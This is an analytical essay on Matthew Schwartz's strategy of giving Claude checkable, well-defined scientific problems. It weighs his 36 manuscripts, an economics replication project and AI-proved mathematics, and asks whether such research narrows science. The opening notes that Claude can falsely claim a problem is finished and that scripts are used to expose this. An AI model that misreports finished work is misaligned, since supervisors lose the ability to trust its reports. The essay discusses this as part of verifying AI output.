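Claude can falsely claim to have finished any problem, but a suitable problem has a script that exposes the false claim. No such script exists for a question like why a forest is diverse, so the supervisor has to read the work and often has to know the field.

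Bounded steps limit the harm from Claude's wrong time estimates, although a well-chosen problem doesn't make the estimates themselves more accurate. A step that should take an hour looks suspicious after three, but a vague three-month project can fall behind for weeks before anyone is sure it is late.

The acceptance test can't detect grinding, since a formula that took three weeks passes as easily as one that took an hour. A known method is one sign of a suitable problem, but it may encourage grinding because there is nearly always a slow route that works. A supervisor also needs to watch the running jobs, because the finished results don't show the wasted time.

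## How well the strategy has worked

The summer's work produced 36 manuscripts in 18 fields. According to Zinner, Schwartz is still exploring and verifying all of them, although the headline of DeepTech's account describes him as sweeping through 36 hard problems. The summer's rate of nearly three manuscripts a week and December's rate of one paper in two weeks aren't really comparable, because the December paper went through 110 drafts before he released it and he had 19 collaborators in the summer.

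### Who wrote the papers

In the BootLoops paper, Schwartz cites 17 companion papers, 11 of which he wrote alone and six with other researchers. If all 17 are among the 36, they make up almost half of that total.

| Subject | By Schwartz alone | With a specialist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feynman integrals, string theory and the BootLoops programs | 6 | 0 |
| Biology, statistics and earth science | 0 | 6 |
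| Medicine, public policy and old texts | 5 | 0 |

Schwartz could largely judge the papers in the first row himself, since even string theory borders on his field. Each paper in the second row has a co-author who works on its subject. For example, he wrote about how oxygen built up in the atmosphere with the geochemist David Johnston, and about mixtures with the statistician Subhabrata Sen.

The five papers in the last row cover clinical trials, Medicare's star ratings, the ozone standard, disputed authorship and the Voynich manuscript. None has a co-author from its field. Schwartz thanks 23 people for advice and collaboration, including several linguists and the political scientist Gary King, so experts may still have read some of the five. But his other projects outside physics had nearly always needed a specialist to guide them.

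An audit probably needs this steering least, because Medicare's rules specify what to calculate and insurers already go to court over the answer. The value of the clinical-trials paper is more doubtful. A few thousand simulations usually give a trial's false-alarm rate to within a fraction of a percentage point, so a trial statistician might see little use for exact values, as O'Dwyer expected ecologists to see little use for the forest result.

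The Voynich paper carries the greatest risk. Schwartz titled it *How the Voynich Manuscript was written*, a bold claim about a book that scholars have failed to explain for more than a century. Exact enumeration can rule out a proposed reading, but an expert in medieval handwriting and book-making would have to judge whether an account of how the book was made is plausible.

### Few outside checks so far

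The companion papers Schwartz cites are files on the BootLoops website, and two months is a short time for a journal to review a paper. The BootLoops paper gives results only for the thirty Feynman integrals and the Watson integral. For the other fields, Schwartz describes the calculation and why it might be useful. O'Dwyer and Desai, the specialists whose verdicts DeepTech reports in most detail, both later worked with him.

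It is also hard to tell how many of the results are new. Schwartz knows much of the literature in his own field, but elsewhere he has to rely on searches and his collaborators. In *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, Torres (2026) reports that René Bekkers, a researcher in Amsterdam, tested 15 AI tools for literature search. Bekkers already knew of 48 replication studies on charitable giving. The best tool found about a third of them, and all 15 together found half.

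Suppose that half of Claude's proposed connections are already in the literature, and that a search finds a third of those. Out of 100 proposals, the search would catch about 17 of the 50 old ones. The other 33 would be among the 83 that appeared new, making up about 40% of them. Searches in mathematics or genetics may do better, but it would still help to have a specialist who remembers the earlier paper.

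The 36 manuscripts came from about 400 candidates. Schwartz once criticised the developers of "AI scientists" for running hundreds of trials and declaring the best one interesting. The same criticism may apply to him, depending on when he dropped the other candidates. Dropping an idea before doing the calculation is ordinary planning, but if he dropped many because the results were dull, the surviving manuscripts make the method look better than it is.

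### A project that counted every attempt

The economics project's success rate can be measured against a known number of attempts. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) applied the same procedure to 4,452 replication packages from five leading journals. These packages are the bundles of data and code that economists publish with their articles. According to DeepTech, they contain about 30,000 programs, which the workflow translated from commercial software such as Stata and MATLAB into open-source code. It then reran the analyses and compared the results with almost every number in the articles' tables.

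The system flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%). The share of articles that contain mistakes could be lower, because a rerun can also differ when the translated program draws different random numbers or uses another default setting. Suppose each article has 200 numbers in its tables, and the rerun has a 0.75% chance of getting each one wrong. About 78% of articles would then show at least one discrepancy even if every published number were correct. To find the real error rate, someone could draw a random sample of the flagged articles and ask their authors to trace each difference.

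A result more directly relevant to Schwartz's strategy is that in 496 articles, or 11%, the system made a calculation more than ten times faster with similar or better accuracy. This is the closest thing to a measure of how often a language model improves on the methods specialists use. It is imperfect because some of the gain may come from rewriting slow code in a faster language, which requires no knowledge of a distant field.

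For 923 articles, or 21%, the system also developed an extension that fit the original article's goals and assumptions. Such an extension may still not interest economists, just as the first forest calculation did not interest ecologists.

The economics paper also shows that Schwartz's tie to Anthropic goes beyond funding. He worked on it as a contractor for the company, and Zinner describes him as a visiting researcher there. Andrews and Shapiro are economists with their own reputations at stake, which is some protection against bias, and the public code lets other economists check individual articles.

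### Better problems or a better model?

Schwartz changed models at the same time as he changed the type of problem, so his two experiments cover only two of the four combinations of model and problem type needed for a proper comparison.

| Model | Conventional project, supervised like a student's | Claude-shaped problem, with BootLoops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | One paper after 50 to 60 hours of supervision | No reported result |
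| Claude Fable 5 | No reported result | 36 manuscripts, still under verification |

Testing the two untried combinations of model and problem would help explain the improvement. If Fable 5 could resum another Sudakov shoulder with little help, the newer model would explain much of it. If Opus 4.5 could find the closed form of a two-loop integral with BootLoops, then a well-chosen problem and good tools could make up for a weaker model. The integral would have to be a new one, because Claude developed the toolkit while solving the thirty on Schwartz's list. Even then, Opus would be using programs that Fable had written, so its success would depend partly on the stronger model.

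Claude's productivity is therefore weak evidence for the value of choosing better problems. Schwartz's claim that the right problem makes Claude's work easier to trust is stronger. In December he spent hours finding a wrong factorization formula in a draft that looked professional. A script that compares a closed form with an independent value gives the same result whichever model proposed the formula. A better model might make fewer mistakes, but its supervisor would still need a way to find the rest.

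### Calculations that other people chose

Claude's nine-loop amplitude is a useful comparison because a person chose the problem. Von Hippel picked a type of calculation he knew to be hard, having tried something similar. In 4 gravitons' *It Got to My Field* (2026), a follow-up on his blog, he explains that physicists had refined a clear recipe for it over several papers. He had expected the recipe to take so much computing power that someone would have to invent a new technique instead.

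Anthropic's team used Claude Science with a model that was already public, and the work cost about $1,000. At least 90% of the computing cost went to running the language model, and the rest went to the calculation itself. Another group got most of the result at around the same time with much less help from AI. Von Hippel wasn't surprised, because he thinks good scientific AI systems can now carry out this kind of recipe consistently.

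Schwartz's account is limited as evidence because Anthropic paid him for his time and he hasn't seen the logs of Claude's work. But he refused to sign even a confidentiality agreement, and he points out that other physicists can soon expose any exaggeration by trying similar problems with the same tools.

The nine-loop problem meets some of the criteria for a Claude-shaped problem, because physicists knew the method and programs could do the work. It did not depend on breadth, since the method came from the same small subfield as the question. This suggests that a well-defined calculation may matter more to Claude's success than a connection between distant fields. The result also had an audience from the start, whereas Schwartz had to find his afterwards, because von Hippel had chosen what he calls a significant next step in an existing research programme.

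But choosing a problem that people are already working on can cause friction. Anthropic contacted the physicist Lance Dixon, who has studied such amplitudes for many years, only after Claude had solved the problem. Von Hippel had expected the company to speak to an academic first and felt "blindsided". He has since asked it to consult the scientists involved before trying any of the other problems he listed. Schwartz's approach has the advantage that an unexplored pairing of fields is less likely to be someone's current project.

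A long calculation needs checks along the way, even if it follows a clear recipe. If each step depends on the one before and a model gets each right 98% of the time, the chance that it gets 30 steps right is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. A reliable test after each step would show the supervisor which step to redo.

### Famous problems and their price

Recent results in mathematics suggest that researchers don't have to choose modest problems to get answers that are easy to check. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in September. A proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which describes patterns in the prime numbers more precisely than earlier proven results, followed two months later. Torres reports that Levent Alpöge's proof exists only in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mathematicians are organising a joint project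 to write a version people can read.

Both were famous open problems for which nobody knew a method that would work, so they fail one of the tests for a Claude-shaped problem. But like Schwartz's integrals, they have solutions that are far easier to check than to find, since a computer can check a proof in Lean. They also matter to many more people than the integrals do.

A computer check of a proof covers only the statement that someone has entered. Torres gives an example from November, when OpenAI published a paper fixing the exponent of matrix multiplication at 9/4. The exponent describes how the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size. The theorem in the paper allows algorithms that use division, but the Lean version covers only those that don't, and the computer did not check the step between them. That gap may be easy to close, because the mathematician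 Volker Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove divisions from such algorithms, at least in most number systems. A similar error in BootLoops would be a formula that matches to thirty digits but belongs to a slightly different integral.

Schwartz could reply that most scientists can't afford to attack famous problems in this way. 4 gravitons puts the cost of the Navier–Stokes solution at $15 million, which is 15,000 times the $1,000 cost of the nine-loop calculation. Von Hippel has applied for grants that set aside more than $1,000 a year for travel, so an ordinary physicist could afford at least one such calculation. A known method also makes success more likely, which matters to someone with a small budget and a student who needs a result.

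This argument works well when a single researcher has one well-chosen problem. It weakens as the number of problems grows, because specialists have to decide which ones matter. If O'Dwyer spent two hours judging each of 15,000 results, he would need about 15 years of full-time work. Cheaper computing alone won't reduce that time.

### Does the strategy narrow science?

If scientists choose problems to suit a tool, research may drift towards whatever the tool does well. Something like this happened with earlier forms of AI, and the political scientist Henry Farrell discusses the evidence in Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*. James Evans and his co-authors used BERT, an early language model, to search about 41 million natural science papers for those that relied on machine learning. Scientists who used machine learning published more papers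 with fewer co-authors, were more likely to be cited, and tended to advance faster in their careers.

Meanwhile, Evans and his co-authors report in their abstract that the range of topics across the research as a whole shrank by 4.63%, and that scientists' engagement with one another fell by 22%. They describe popular topics turning into "lonely crowds", where many people work on overlapping questions but build less on each other's papers.

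One likely reason is that machine learning needs a lot of data, which draws researchers towards subjects where data are plentiful. Claude did something similar in the genetics project, where it first chose the largest database it could find. Exact calculation can work with small datasets, so it doesn't require researchers to narrow their choice of subjects in this way, but a model may still default to the largest dataset unless someone intervenes.

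Farrell expects language models to make the problem worse by turning research into genres. His example from political science is the survey experiment, in which researchers give different groups different versions of a question and compare their answers. Survey experiments are a dependable way to get published, so young researchers copy the format, and many of the resulting papers add little. A language model can produce papers in an established genre very quickly. Farrell cites the political scientist Andy Hall, who suggested that Claude Code would let one academic write thousands of empirical papers a year.

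Schwartz's own papers show signs of becoming a genre. Seven of the 17 companion papers have "exact" in their titles, and several follow the same plan of finding a quantity that a field estimates by simulation, calculating it exactly and describing the improvement. This can be valuable when the estimates are unreliable, but if they are already good enough, another paper of this kind mostly shows that the method works again.

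Schwartz believes that his approach broadens research rather than narrowing it, because it brings together methods and questions from fields that are rarely combined. Farrell partly agrees, in that he thinks language models are very good at mixing genres, but he also thinks they are "remarkably poor at generating usefully novel outputs". They therefore disagree about how often a new mixture produces something useful. It did so in the case of the Watson theorem but not in the first forest result.

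So far, methods have mostly moved in one direction between fields. In the abstract of the BootLoops paper, Schwartz describes bringing tools from mathematics, computer science and physics to genomics, statistics, ecology and other subjects. If those three are among his 18 fields, and each has supplied a method to all of the other 15, that would make 45 of the 306 possible pairings, or about 15%. Applying a method from ecology to a problem in particle physics would be better evidence that Claude can explore the whole range.

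Evans's methods could help settle whether Schwartz's papers really connect separate fields. If they do, the papers should cite groups of papers that other authors seldom cite together, and later papers from both fields should cite them. It will take several years to collect enough citations for this test, and citations to Schwartz's own companion papers should not count.

### Rigorous but less novel

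A much larger experiment produced a pattern similar to Schwartz's. Torres summarises *A Society of AI Scientists* (Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors, 19 November 2026), in which 936 AI agents in 35 labs run by people produced 936 studies, with code and data, over twelve weeks. Raters who did not know which work came from AI scored these studies higher than recent preprints by human researchers for rigor and for keeping claims in proportion to the evidence, but lower for novelty and significance.

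O'Dwyer and Desai took much the same view of Claude's first results in their fields. The larger experiment makes it less likely that Schwartz was unlucky with his first few projects, or that the weakness comes from his preference for exact calculation.

A high score for rigor doesn't prove that a result is correct, because raters can reward a paper for listing careful checks without rerunning the checks themselves. The organisers have released all the papers, code, reviews and chat logs, so other researchers can rerun a sample and see how many of the results hold up.

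Schwartz's strategy requires experts to fix the lack of novelty, but the experiment doesn't show whether they can. Organisers could test this by giving half of the agents a specialist who is allowed to change the question after the first result, leaving the other half to continue alone, and having raters compare the finished papers. Schwartz has two detailed examples of a specialist improving a project, but no matching projects that went ahead without one.

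### Who will train the experts?

The strategy relies on experienced scientists, but it gives Claude much of the work that scientists have traditionally learned from. Schwartz told Claude to write the missing code for published methods and reproduce the results, work he might once have given a graduate student. Zinner quotes him as admitting, "I still don't know how to train graduate students." Two years ago he would have recommended that students take a Python course for engineers, but he no longer thinks they need it.

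The weeks that Schwartz once spent on such code were not all wasted, even if Claude now needs only minutes. Zinner notes that writing and checking the code may have helped Schwartz understand the calculation, even though his algorithm was inefficient. That understanding helps him notice when Claude's claims about physics are wrong.

The forest project depended more directly on a student's work. O'Dwyer gave it a new direction that grew out of his earlier work with his graduate student Kenneth Jops. If professors had given all such work to Claude, O'Dwyer might still have had the idea, but there would be one fewer young ecologist able to judge later results.

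Some evidence points the other way. In the study of 41 million papers, those that used AI had about two junior authors on average, compared with nearly three on other papers. Yet Evans and his co-authors estimated that junior scientists who adopted AI became project leaders about 1.4 years sooner, judging by when they first appeared as last author. Most of these papers predate generative AI, and early adopters of new methods may have been more ambitious to begin with.

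Supervising Claude can also teach something. Its estimates of how long a calculation would take were so unreliable that Schwartz developed his own sense of when to let it continue and when to make it look for another method. But he already had decades of experience in physics. A student who starts by supervising Claude might learn when a calculation is taking too long without learning to recognise a wrong factorization formula. As an easy precaution, students could derive some results by hand before they see Claude's version, and work on problems where they can check their answers with the thirty-digit test.
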